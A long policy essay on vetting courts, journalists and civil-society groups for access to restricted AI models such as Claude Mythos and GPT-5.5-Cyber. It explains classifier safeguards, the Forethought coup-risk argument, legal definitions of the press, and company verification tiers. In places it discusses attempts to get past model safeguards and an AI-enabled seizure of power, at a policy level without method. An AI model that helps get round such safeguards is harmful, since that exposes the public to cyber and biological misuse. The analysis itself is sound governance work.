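# Vetting courts, journalists and civil-society groups for access to restricted AI models

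## Restricted AI models and the case for giving overseers access

A frontier model is an AI model whose performance is at or near the best achieved at the time. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2026, some of these companies have limited their most capable systems, or versions with fewer built-in refusals, to approved users. Most approved users of these restricted models so far are cybersecurity firms, operators of critical infrastructure, governments and biomedical researchers. Courts, news organisations and civil-society groups have a different claim to access. They are accountability institutions, meaning that part of their work is to check what governments and companies do, and the bodies they check increasingly use AI. Whether they should also have access to restricted models depends first on what the restriction withholds.

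### One model in two versions

Developers use two kinds of safeguards against misuse of a model. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, separate AI systems that screen the traffic and can stop the model from answering. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing one. Requests that triggered a classifier went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users saw a notice of the switch. Claude Mythos 5, launched the same day, is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity classifiers removed for a small group of security partners. Anthropic also planned a variant for selected biologists that removed the biology and chemistry classifiers but kept the cybersecurity ones.

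The company offers one model in two versions because the model is dual-use. A security engineer who wants to patch a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may type the same question, and there is little besides the text for a classifier to use in telling them apart. Fable therefore blocks both, while the company provides Mythos to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

As of December 2026, the latest versions of Anthropic's two models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the two models as having different levels of safeguards, with those on Mythos designed for security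 and life-science work. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described a variant of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for security researchers whom OpenAI had vetted.

What separates the general version from the restricted one changes quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model of this class, to a limited group of organisations because it judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) noted that the company put a version on general sale less than three months later. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology questions to the weaker model, a deliberately crude setting that Anthropic said let it release the model weeks or months sooner. By August the company had cut those blocks by about 85 per cent, though *Anthropic loosens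 Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that virology and toxicology stayed barred. The argument for special access has to account for these changes, because an overseer who lacks some ability in June may well have it by September.

### Four kinds of access

"Access" can mean at least four things, which differ a good deal in usefulness and danger. An overseer might receive a stronger or unreleased model, a version that refuses fewer requests, free or cheap computing power, or records of how other people use a model.

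Most accountability work needs no restricted model. Reporters, court staff and campaigners work mostly with leaked files, contracts, accounts, filings and transcripts, and the public version is very good at these. At its launch Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on a finance benchmark that tests reasoning over documents, charts and tables, and it could stay on task across millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). Anthropic found that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions triggered no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about malware or nerve agents. A newsroom investigating a chemical attack would presumably trigger the fallback far more often.

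The obstacle for a small organisation may be money. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input. If a page holds about 500 words, a leak of 100,000 pages comes to some 67 million tokens, so one reading costs a little over $500 for input alone. An investigation that sends automated agents through the same files fifty times would spend more than $26,000, which is a serious expense for a local paper, though not for a ministry. Subsidised computing would help, without giving recipients any dangerous ability they could not already buy.

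Fewer refusals matter in a narrower set of cases, most clearly in spyware analysis. A civil-society laboratory that examines a dissident's phone has to take hostile code apart and work out which flaw let it in. OpenAI made its GPT-5.5 variant for similar tasks, which resemble the attack work that filters are meant to block. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company had been deliberately conservative with Fable 5 and that some legitimate security work might be routed away from it. It is harder to say how much the analyst loses. The US government's restriction on Fable 5 in June led to a close review of one set of reported vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same ones. The fallback may be good enough for routine analysis, but it may not be for a new and sophisticated intrusion.

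Restriction also hinders people who test models. Suppose a researcher wants to know how readily the model behind Fable would help with a cyberattack. The prompts trigger the classifier and Opus 4.8 writes the answers, so the researcher measures the classifier and a different model. Only a version without that classifier would give the researcher an answer. But someone who studies political slant, invented case law or flattery of officials should test the public version, because it is the one the public uses.

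Before a model is released, there is no general version to fall back on, so overseers without access can't use it even for ordinary document work. That was the position between April and June 2026, when only a limited group had Mythos Preview, and it may recur with each new model. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that under a recent US executive order, parts of the government will have frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. A month is short compared with the length of a court case, but less clearly short compared with the pace of AI development.

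Overseers can examine records of AI use without access to a restricted model. They most often want to know what an agency did, and they can learn this from a log that shows which agency sent what request to which system. Forethought's proposals rely heavily on such records, and hardly any of them require a model with its refusals removed. The article calls for comprehensive logging of government AI use, with the logs treated as federal records, and for software that flags suspicious behaviour to congressional committees or to something like the court that supervises US intelligence surveillance. It also calls for more capacity at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine AI in national security work. Civil-society groups would file systematic freedom-of-information requests for procurement records and usage logs, and would track executive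 orders and emergency declarations automatically. Legislators and judges would get training, custom tools and technical experts on secondment.

One practical obstacle is that government contracts often require zero data retention, meaning the AI company keeps no copy of prompts and answers. Unless the agency keeps its own log, outsiders have no records to request. The article also acknowledges that civil-society monitoring may achieve least in classified work, where it may be most needed.

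### The argument from exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for sharing strong AI with overseers. The paper is about how a small group could seize power, whether company executives, a head of state or military officers, and access for journalists is a small part of its long list of remedies.

AI will eventually surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, the skills that matter for taking and holding power. "AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, said this would require systems far more capable than those available at the time, but that such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

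Access to restricted AI models will tend to concentrate among a few people. Training costs drive out smaller developers, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research can get further ahead of its competitors. A government may merge the remaining projects on security grounds. Within a project, ordinary staff will not have access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or head of state can demand an exemption. AI systems may also replace the researchers who would otherwise have seen what was happening.

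A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI needs fewer accomplices and faces weaker opponents. Coups and other large abuses of power have always required many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse. A group with a large AI workforce can do without their cooperation. It can also get better advice than its opponents on finding legal loopholes, planning campaigns and deciding when to act. If everyone had the same abilities, the authors reason, taking over a country would still be hard, because different actors could keep each other in check.

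Developers should share the abilities of restricted models with several independent parties. The paper would recommend making everything public if coups were the only danger. Because there are other dangers, it recommends sharing some abilities more widely than others.

| Ability | Who should have it, according to Forethought | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, forecasting and general intellectual work | The public wherever possible; failing that, a wide set of trusted actors | Rules against misuse, especially where few people have access |
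| Cyber | At first only those securing critical systems; others later | Close monitoring by several parties |
| AI research and development | Employees on several teams, auditors and evaluation bodies | Logging and review, stricter for projects that use a lot of computing |
| Military | No wide sharing | Oversight by several government bodies |

The paper lists journalists, civil-society groups and academics as trusted actors only in the appendix, and only for capabilities in strategy and general intellectual work that a developer has decided not to release. For these, it recommends giving them the same level of access as the head of state and the company's own executives. The main text says companies should share information with the same groups where possible. Legislators appear throughout the paper. Courts are not on the list of trusted actors, though the paper recommends including them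 among the overseers of any single national AI project. In a conversation with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar did favour access for courts. One of the measures she supported was making sure that the judiciary, the legislature and investigative journalists all have frontier AI, and not just the executive.

Given the products on sale in December 2026, the argument supports giving overseers access to restricted models less strongly than it first appears to. Mythos differs from Fable in cyber and biology, and Forethought wants a few defenders to get cyber capabilities first, under heavy monitoring. Fable, which anyone can buy, already has the strategic and analytical skills that Forethought wants to be widely available. The argument applies much more strongly to models that a company or government is using internally and has not released, because the analytical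 skills of those models are exclusive too. An accountability institution that relied on the argument would do better to ask for early access to the general version than for a version with the cyber filters off.

The argument relies on scenarios, and the paper says it is unclear how much of an advantage AI will have over humans in strategy and persuasion. I think the weakest step is the assumption that overseers who have access to a model will act as a check.

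A newspaper with an excellent strategic adviser can spot a legal manoeuvre sooner and explain it better, but it still depends on courts to rule, officials to obey the rulings and readers to care. Sharing access also works only if the recipients are independent of the person they are meant to restrain, so giving it to ten organisations chosen by a head of state adds little protection against that leader.

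### Another recipient, another route to misuse

The argument against giving overseers access is that each additional recipient is another way for a dangerous ability to reach someone who will misuse it. The recipient may be dishonest, an employee may be careless or under threat, or an intruder may take over an account. Anthropic expects determined attempts to get past the safeguards on Mythos-class models because criminals could make money from the abilities those safeguards block, and criminals have the same motive to steal an approved user's password. The size of the added risk depends on the ability and on the controls around it.

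Forethought treats coups and proliferation, meaning the spread of a dangerous ability to terrorists or hostile states, as risks that both depend on who has access. It strongly recommends against leaving such an ability with one actor, but giving it to more people is only one way to avoid that. A developer can also decline to build a version without guardrails, or require several people to approve each use of it, executives included. Where an ability stays restricted, Forethought wants trusted actors at least to be able to monitor its use through saved logs and transcripts. For cyber and biology, these options look better than giving newsrooms the tool itself, except for the few groups that do forensic work on spyware. For strategy and analysis, giving more people access looks better, since Forethought thinks wide sharing is unlikely to cause catastrophe and most of these skills are beneficial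 when publicly available.

Once people agree on how widely to share a model, somebody still has to choose the recipients. At present AI companies make most of these choices, though the US government was consulted on Mythos. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview before the company widened access to more than 200 companies and governments in early June. A security firm that is refused access loses a commercial advantage, but a newspaper that investigates AI companies, or a group that is suing the government over surveillance, would have to ask the people it scrutinises for access, and ask again each time its approval came up for renewal.

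## Deciding who counts as a court, a journalist or a civil-society organisation

An AI company or government that offers a restricted model to accountability institutions needs a rule for who may apply. American lawmakers have been defining who counts as a journalist since 1896, when Maryland passed the first law that let reporters keep their sources secret. Some definitions depend on what a person does, some on who employs them, and others on whether they belong to a professional body or hold a licence. Civil-society groups and courts also have legal definitions, which grew out of tax law, UN procedure and the right to a fair trial. None of these definitions was written with dangerous software in mind, so a gatekeeper (whoever decides which applicants receive access) cannot simply copy them.

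### Three tests for a journalist

A function test counts anyone who gathers news for the public as a journalist. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an official interpretation of the treaty article on free expression, describes journalism as "a function shared by a wide range of actors", including bloggers and people who publish their own work as well as full-time reporters. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2022) calls this a functional definition and thinks states should observe it.

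The PRESS Act, a US bill that would stop federal agencies and courts from forcing reporters to identify their sources, has similar wording. The Fulcrum, an American news site, reprints its definition of a journalist as someone who "regularly gathers, prepares, collects, photographs, records, writes, edits, reports, investigates, or publishes" public-interest news or information. An applicant needs no employer, salary or outlet, and the only real requirement is to do this work regularly. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which gives journalists legal help, told Congress that the bill had passed the House without objection in two consecutive Congresses, but it is still not law. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* (November 2026), the bill came close in 2024 until Donald Trump ordered Republicans to block it.

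New York's law uses an institution test. It protects the "professional journalist", who gathers or writes news "for gain or livelihood" for a newspaper, magazine, news agency or similar outlet. According to the text on the New York State Senate's site, a magazine counts only if it has been published for at least a year, has a paid circulation and has a particular class of postal registration. The journalist must work for the outlet "either as a regular employee or as one otherwise professionally affiliated", a phrase given in full in a 2017 State Senate bill. Legislators last amended this definition in 1981. The 2017 bill would have added the "web log" to the list of outlets, and a bill in the 2025–2026 legislative session would do the same. The NYCLU's *Journalist Shield Law* (2003), a memo from the state's civil-liberties union, supported a bill to extend the law to book publishers.

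New York's list has no entry for podcasts, but it ends with a catch-all for any "other professional medium or agency" that regularly handles news. A judge could therefore still admit a podcast or a website, though the applicant would have to argue for it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Pablo Torre shows why we need the PRESS Act* (September 2026) describes a podcaster whose work was clearly journalism. Torre used confidential sources to report on payments by a basketball team to its star player, and federal prosecutors then opened an investigation.

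A membership test leaves more of the judgement to the profession. The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) combines such a test with a general definition. It defines a media service provider as a person or company "whose professional activity is to provide a media service" and that takes editorial responsibility for what it publishes. The preamble includes freelancers and podcasts but excludes corporate communication and most amateur posts. To be protected against sudden takedowns on the largest online platforms, a provider must also declare that a regulator oversees it or that it adheres to "a co-regulatory or self-regulatory mechanism governing editorial standards". The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) gives press councils and professional orders as examples of such mechanisms.

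The platform, a private company, decides whether to accept the declaration, so the scheme is fairly similar to an AI company vetting newsrooms. The provider makes the declaration by ticking boxes on a standard form. Under the guidelines, the platform should not reject the form because supporting documents are missing or because the provider's content breaks the platform's own rules. If the platform has reasonable doubts about the regulator or press council, it must ask that body. A provider whose declaration is rejected can go to mediation, and the platform must publish yearly figures on its rejections and the reasons for them.

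Such a light check suits a modest benefit. An accepted provider gets a statement of reasons and normally 24 hours to reply before the platform suspends or hides its content. A false declaration would do far more damage if it unlocked help with cyberattacks. On the form, providers also declare that they are editorially independent of EU states, political parties, foreign countries and bodies that foreign countries control or finance. Companies are not on the list, so a newsroom controlled by an AI company could truthfully make this declaration, although a press council might object.

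Compulsory state licensing goes further than membership. The UN Human Rights Committee considers general state systems for registering or licensing journalists incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 1985 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of a Costa Rican law that barred people outside the country's journalists' association from working as reporters. The UN committee does accept limited accreditation where journalists need privileged access to a particular place or event, if the criteria are objective and non-discriminatory. Access to a restricted model is arguably more like a place at a press conference than a licence to practise, because a reporter without it can still report, though this becomes less true as more of the work depends on AI.

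### Why the Supreme Court was wary of defining the press

The best-known case in which American judges declined to define who counts as a journalist is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Branzburg v. Hayes*, from 1972. Reporters had argued that the First Amendment let them withhold confidential information from grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring criminal charges. The majority rejected the claim, partly because judges who created such a privilege would sooner or later have to decide who qualified for it. The justices called this "a questionable procedure" because press freedom belongs to the "lonely pamphleteer who uses carbon paper or a mimeograph" as much as to a large city publisher. They added that lecturers, pollsters, novelists, academic researchers and dramatists also inform the public, and that almost any author could claim to rely on confidential sources.

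The U.S. Supreme Court has considered, in a footnote, criminals who start a newspaper as cover. Judges would find it hard to identify such a sham because the First Amendment ordinarily forbids courts to examine what a publication says, or its motives, truthfulness or taste. The Court concluded that judges who protected some publications and not others would inevitably discriminate by content. Anyone who vets newsrooms faces the same difficulty. The best evidence that a newsroom is real is its published work, and a gatekeeper who reads that work closely will find it hard to ignore whether the coverage is friendly.

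The Court left legislatures free to draw the line, and most have done so. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor of the PRESS Act, counts 48 states and the District of Columbia as having some form of shield law or reporter's privilege, and notes that the protections vary widely. The First Amendment restrains government and generally does not bind private firms, so *Branzburg* would not stop an AI company from giving a restricted model only to newspapers whose coverage it liked. The case is useful to such a company mainly as a warning that defining who is a journalist can quickly become a judgement on what they publish.

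### Civil-society groups

Registration is the easiest thing to check about a civil-society group. In England and Wales a charity is an institution "established for charitable purposes only", and US tax law exempts bodies "organized and operated exclusively" for charitable, educational and similar purposes. These tests of purpose can be hard to meet for groups that challenge governments. In *McGovern v Attorney-General*, in the early 1980s, an English judge held that a trust created by Amnesty International was not charitable because its aims included changing the laws and policies of foreign governments. Parliament later added human rights to the list of charitable purposes, but a body whose main purpose is political still cannot register as a charity. The American Civil Liberties Union deals with a similar problem in the US by running two organisations with a shared name and cause, a charitable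 foundation that does most of the litigation and a separate body that lobbies. A gatekeeper who asked for proof of charitable status would admit the foundation and turn away the lobbying body.

Judging a group by its stated purpose, without requiring registration, is a looser test, because anybody can quickly write a founding document that promises to defend privacy or expose corruption. A record of past work is harder to fake. The UN Human Rights Committee observes that people who gather, analyse and publish information on human rights, including judges and lawyers, face the same kinds of attack as journalists. By that reasoning, a campaign group that investigates and publishes could qualify through its function, whatever its legal form.

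The UN's 1996 rules for admitting non-governmental organisations to its proceedings add tests of money and age. A group should draw its basic resources mainly from its national affiliates or individual members, and if it doesn't, it must explain why. It must also have existed for at least two years. Requiring an explanation seems wiser than a flat ban, because outside money matters most when it comes from somebody the group is supposed to check. A privacy group with a grant from a foreign ministry may be a good critic of an AI company, while an institute that lives on the company's donations is a doubtful one even if it takes no state money. The age rule keeps out newly invented front groups, but it also excludes groups that citizens have just formed in response to a real problem.

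### Courts and the people who work in them

Courts seem easier to identify, since statutes create them and their judges' names are public. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing by a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". When the EU's Court of Justice decides which national bodies may send it questions, it considers whether the body is permanent, has compulsory jurisdiction, applies rules of law and is independent, among other factors. Independence causes most of the difficulty. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not a tribunal established by law, because one of its judges had taken a place that parliament had already filled. The ruling came more than five years after the appointment. Until then, an AI company that received an application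 from such a tribunal would have had to accept its official status or judge a foreign judiciary itself.

Approving a court also leaves open who may use the model there. Judges and their clerks mostly research law and read evidence, so their strongest claim is to early access to the general version. A technical expert in a hacking or spyware trial is more likely to need a version with fewer refusals. US federal judges can appoint such an expert themselves. The expert's role lasts for one case, so it would make sense for the permission to end with it.

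Defence lawyers are hard to include in any definition of a court because they work for the accused, who may be a hacker the safeguards are meant to stop. But prosecutors belong to the government and may have access to restricted models through it, and a defendant whose lawyer has only the public version cannot test the prosecution's technical evidence on equal terms. A sensible compromise would be for the judge to order access for an independent defence expert, without letting the lawyer or the client use the model directly.

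### Seven hard cases

The table applies the tests to seven kinds of applicant whose status people are likely to dispute. The function column uses the PRESS Act's wording, the institution column uses New York's, and the membership column uses the EU declaration. The funding column assumes a strict rule against money from governments, political parties or AI companies. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and a court might well disagree with some.

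| Applicant | Function | Institution | Membership | Charity registration | Independent funding | Two-year record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance reporter | Yes | With a commission | If a press council covers freelancers | No | Usually | If established |
| Partisan outlet | Yes | Yes, if it pays staff | Unless a party controls it | Unlikely | Unless a party pays | If established |
| State-funded broadcaster | Yes | Yes | If editorially independent | Seldom | No | Yes |
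| Newsroom in exile | Yes | If it pays staff | If a host-country council accepts it | If the host country registers it | Often not | If work before exile counts |
| Litigating advocacy group | If it publishes findings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Usually | Depends on donors | Yes |
| Unregistered local group | If it publishes regularly | No | No | No | Probably, but hard to prove | Seldom |
| Company-funded institute | If it publishes findings | Unlikely | Unlikely | Often | No | Usually |

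The function test can admit all seven, including the company's institute. The institution and membership tests exclude the institute, but they also exclude the advocacy group and the local group, which are real overseers. Charity registration is the worst test here, because it often admits the institute and always excludes the local group. Only the funding rule reliably excludes the institute, but it also excludes an editorially independent public broadcaster and an exiled newsroom that survives on foreign grants. The EU's wording is better on this point because it is based on editorial independence instead of the source of the money. A publicly funded broadcaster can therefore pass if the government does not control its editors, though somebody still has to verify that.

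Exiles also struggle to provide paperwork. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that in September 2026 US immigration authorities detained Luis Galeano, a Miami journalist who had moved to the United States in 2018 after being exiled from Nicaragua. A journalist in that position can hardly ask the Nicaraguan authorities for a certificate of good standing, and may not have secure papers from the host country either. Published work and the word of other journalists may be the only evidence.

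### Wrongly admitting and wrongly excluding

Every test admits some people who should not have the model and excludes some who should. A stricter test usually reduces wrong admissions but increases wrong exclusions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply and 50 of them are dishonest. A loose function test admits 900 of the 950 honest applicants and 40 of the dishonest ones. A strict institution test admits 600 honest applicants and 10 dishonest ones. Switching to the strict test keeps out 30 more dishonest applicants, but also 300 more honest ones. The switch is worth making only if one wrong admission does more than ten times the harm of one wrong exclusion.

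If a model will go on general sale in a few weeks, wrongly admitting someone to early access probably does little harm, so the loose test is better. If the model's cyber safeguards have been removed, a single dishonest user might attack a hospital, and a ratio of ten to one could be far too low. One programme may therefore need different definitions for different access tiers, which are levels of permission with their own entry conditions and limits. A newspaper could qualify for the first tier by being a newspaper but still have to show forensic skill for the second.

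Shield laws can define journalists broadly because they make separate exceptions for dangerous cases. The PRESS Act, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, would still let courts order disclosure to prevent terrorism or imminent violence, so a judge could treat a blogger as a journalist and still override the protection in an emergency. Access to a model is harder to reverse, because the company can close a user's account but can't take back an exploit the user has already copied. A programme that borrowed the PRESS Act's definition would need its own limits on what the newly admitted users could do.

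Wrong exclusions also fall unevenly, because tests based on employment, registration or a long track record favour large, old organisations in stable countries. If such a test excludes a third of honest applicants, most of those excluded will be freelancers, exiles and small local groups, who may be the only people watching a provincial police force or a government that has shut its independent press. A test's error rate doesn't measure this harm, which depends on who else would do the excluded applicants' work.

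### Approving a task instead of a kind of person

A gatekeeper could avoid much of this difficulty by approving specific tasks instead of types of applicant. The application would describe a task, such as examining a phone for spyware, and nobody would need to decide whether the applicant was a journalist. A lone pamphleteer or an unregistered local group could apply. Approval by task also fits Anthropic's existing practice of lifting its safeguards subject by subject, so permission to study spyware need not include help with virology. The permission can also expire when the work is finished.

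Investigators often cannot describe a project in advance. If they are investigating the AI company, applying for access alerts it. If they are investigating a government that the company consults or sells to, that government may find out too. Even a vague description can expose a source when only a few people knew about the leaked document or the infected phone. Investigations also change direction, and a reporter who begins with one suspicious invoice can't know which files will matter months later.

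*Branzburg* contains a related objection to deciding case by case. The opinion points out that if a privilege depended on a judge's view of each situation, reporters and sources could not predict the outcome. Sources who need certainty before they speak would get little from it. Approval by task has the same weakness. A dissident who is wondering whether to hand over a phone wants to know that the laboratory can analyse it, and a laboratory that still has to apply for access cannot promise that.

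A task description also proves nothing about the person who wrote it. A criminal can claim to be analysing malware for a report as easily as a researcher can. Approval by task still needs some check of identity and competence, so it can make approval by status less important but cannot replace it altogether.

Approving a class of task in advance is one way to reduce the secrecy problem. A forensic laboratory could receive standing permission to analyse suspected spyware on devices whose owners consent, without naming any owner or government. For unusual projects, the applicant could describe the work to someone other than the AI company. Under US federal law, for example, a lawyer whose client cannot afford investigators or experts may ask the judge for them *ex parte*, meaning without the prosecutor present. The judge can then decide whether the defence needs the help without revealing its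 strategy to the prosecution. This arrangement depends on the judge being neutral, which an AI company would not be if it reviewed a newspaper's plans to investigate the company.

Granting access by class of task works well for spyware analysis because the work is narrow and few people can do it. The local group itself might not have to qualify, since it could take the phone to a laboratory that already has permission. Early access to a general model would cover tasks as broad as reading documents and thinking about them, so a broad function test, with published work as the evidence, is more practical for that tier.

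## How AI companies verify applicants for restricted models

The companies that run vetted access programmes ask who an applicant is, what security or biology work it does and how well it protects its accounts. They do not ask whether it is a court, a journalist or a civil-society group. A newspaper or a human-rights laboratory may apply on those terms, but under the published rules, scrutinising governments or companies does not help its application.

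### An idea borrowed from banks

Banks have run checks of this kind for decades. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required them to keep records and report large cash transactions. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress also required them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. A bank must collect at least a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Rules that took effect in 2018 required banks to find out who owned their corporate customers and what each customer wanted the account for, so that they could spot unusual payments. A full know-your-customer check continues after the account is open and is stricter for customers who seem riskier.

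Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out computing power for AI should check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. AI developers have since applied the idea to people who use a finished model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, lists access restrictions among its defences against misuse. A developer can limit a dangerous ability to vetted user groups and particular uses, while also monitoring traffic, training the model to refuse harmful requests and protecting the model from theft.

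*Asymmetry by Design*, published in May 2025 by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes a scheme for cybersecurity called differential access. It describes three approaches that become stricter as the model's abilities become more dangerous. The developer spreads a tool widely under "Promote Access", gives different users different abilities under "Manage Access", and refuses nearly everyone under "Deny by Default". Even in the strictest case, a few defenders get the ability so that they can prepare before attackers have something similar. The scheme ranks applicants mainly by their part in defending computer systems, so it is easier to apply to a bank or a power company than to a reporter or a judge.

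Charities have reason to be wary of the banking model. The Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, found in 2017 that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with their banks, most often delayed transfers. A bank earns little from a small charity with partners in a war zone, so refusing its business is often the cheapest way to deal with the risk. An AI company that sells a few subscriptions to an exiled human-rights group has much the same incentive. AI companies have also largely written their own rules for these checks, while banks carry them out under laws and official supervision.

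### Three tiers at Anthropic

Anthropic's programme for security work began with a single level of access. Under the version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that applied in July 2026, ransomware code and mass theft of data were blocked for everyone, while dual-use work, such as exploiting a known flaw, was blocked for all but approved users. The programme did not then include Mythos. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans to expand the programme, and in October the company replaced the single level with three access tiers.

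Under the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes Mythos 5.2 and recent Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differ in how many cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxes.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Maximum approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for an organisation; one for an individual | Two days |
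| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences; writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Applicants choose business or individual verification in Anthropic's online Verification Portal. Business verification also covers nonprofits, universities and government teams. Individuals need a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and a phone, which they may have to use to take a live selfie. An organisation's administrator goes through the same check and also supplies the organisation's legal name, address and business registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use Claude.

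For Defense Access, this description is the main evidence of purpose. Red Team Access requires more proof, which varies by type of applicant. An established testing firm can show that the public CVE catalogue recently credited it with finding a software vulnerability, or that it belongs to a recognised association of security teams. A smaller firm must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide a recent client reference or a redacted report. Companies and governments with their own red teams (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) must name the team and its leader. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

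Applicants also formally attest that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity at sign-in, and replace their API keys, the long passwords that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static keys in this tier and will require a sign-in method that a fake website cannot capture. Red Team Access adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds centrally managed sign-in and malware protection. Anthropic's software can enforce the rule on keys by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. It is much harder to verify from outside that an organisation has checked its employees' backgrounds.

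Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show they have authority to test critical systems and describe work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Partners from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for selected defenders, moved into this tier without new approval for existing models. Few overseers would need this tier; a laboratory that studies phone spyware, for example, has no reason to test attacks on a power grid. The government's role would matter much more if Anthropic extended joint review to the lower tiers, because a group suing a US agency would then depend partly on the executive branch for approval.

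After approval, individual and small-team plans receive access automatically, but on larger plans an administrator has to assign it to a role or workspace. For the two higher tiers, an organisation can add only people who belong to the team named in its application. Every administrator uses a seat, and if the organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The programme also requires Anthropic to keep prompts and answers, with some exemptions, so that it can look for misuse.

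Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. In October, an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for refusal unrelated to an applicant's honesty. They included the legal environment where an organisation works and the risk that somebody might divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to give access. Anthropic was also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The concern about compulsion is reasonable, since a government that raids a newsroom may gain access to its accounts, but it counts most heavily against newsrooms in repressive countries.

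### OpenAI's route through the same problem

OpenAI announced a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, along with $10 million in credits for cyber defence (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). Individuals went through an automated identity check, and organisations that wanted more permissive models could join a limited partner programme, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April, SecurityBrief US reported, OpenAI widened Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could reverse-engineer compiled software without its source code, the central task in spyware analysis.

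OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, mostly banks and technology or security companies. None was a court, a newsroom or a civil-society group, though one was iVerify, a company whose software looks for spyware on phones. The post included nonprofits and public institutions among the defenders the programme should reach. OpenAI has since invited nonprofits to request subsidised access through its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form, where they explain what they protect and how the credits would help them find and fix security flaws.

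In June the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described as ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August the company reorganised the upper two into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and exploit research. As at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier, Blue, though OpenAI acknowledges that some hold Red access as an exception.

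OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the tiers by how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue access therefore makes almost no difference to anyone who has to rebuild an exploit to prove how it worked. OpenAI chose requests that the general model was likely to refuse, so the figures are a poor guide to routine malware analysis, where Blue access removes filters that would otherwise interrupt the work.

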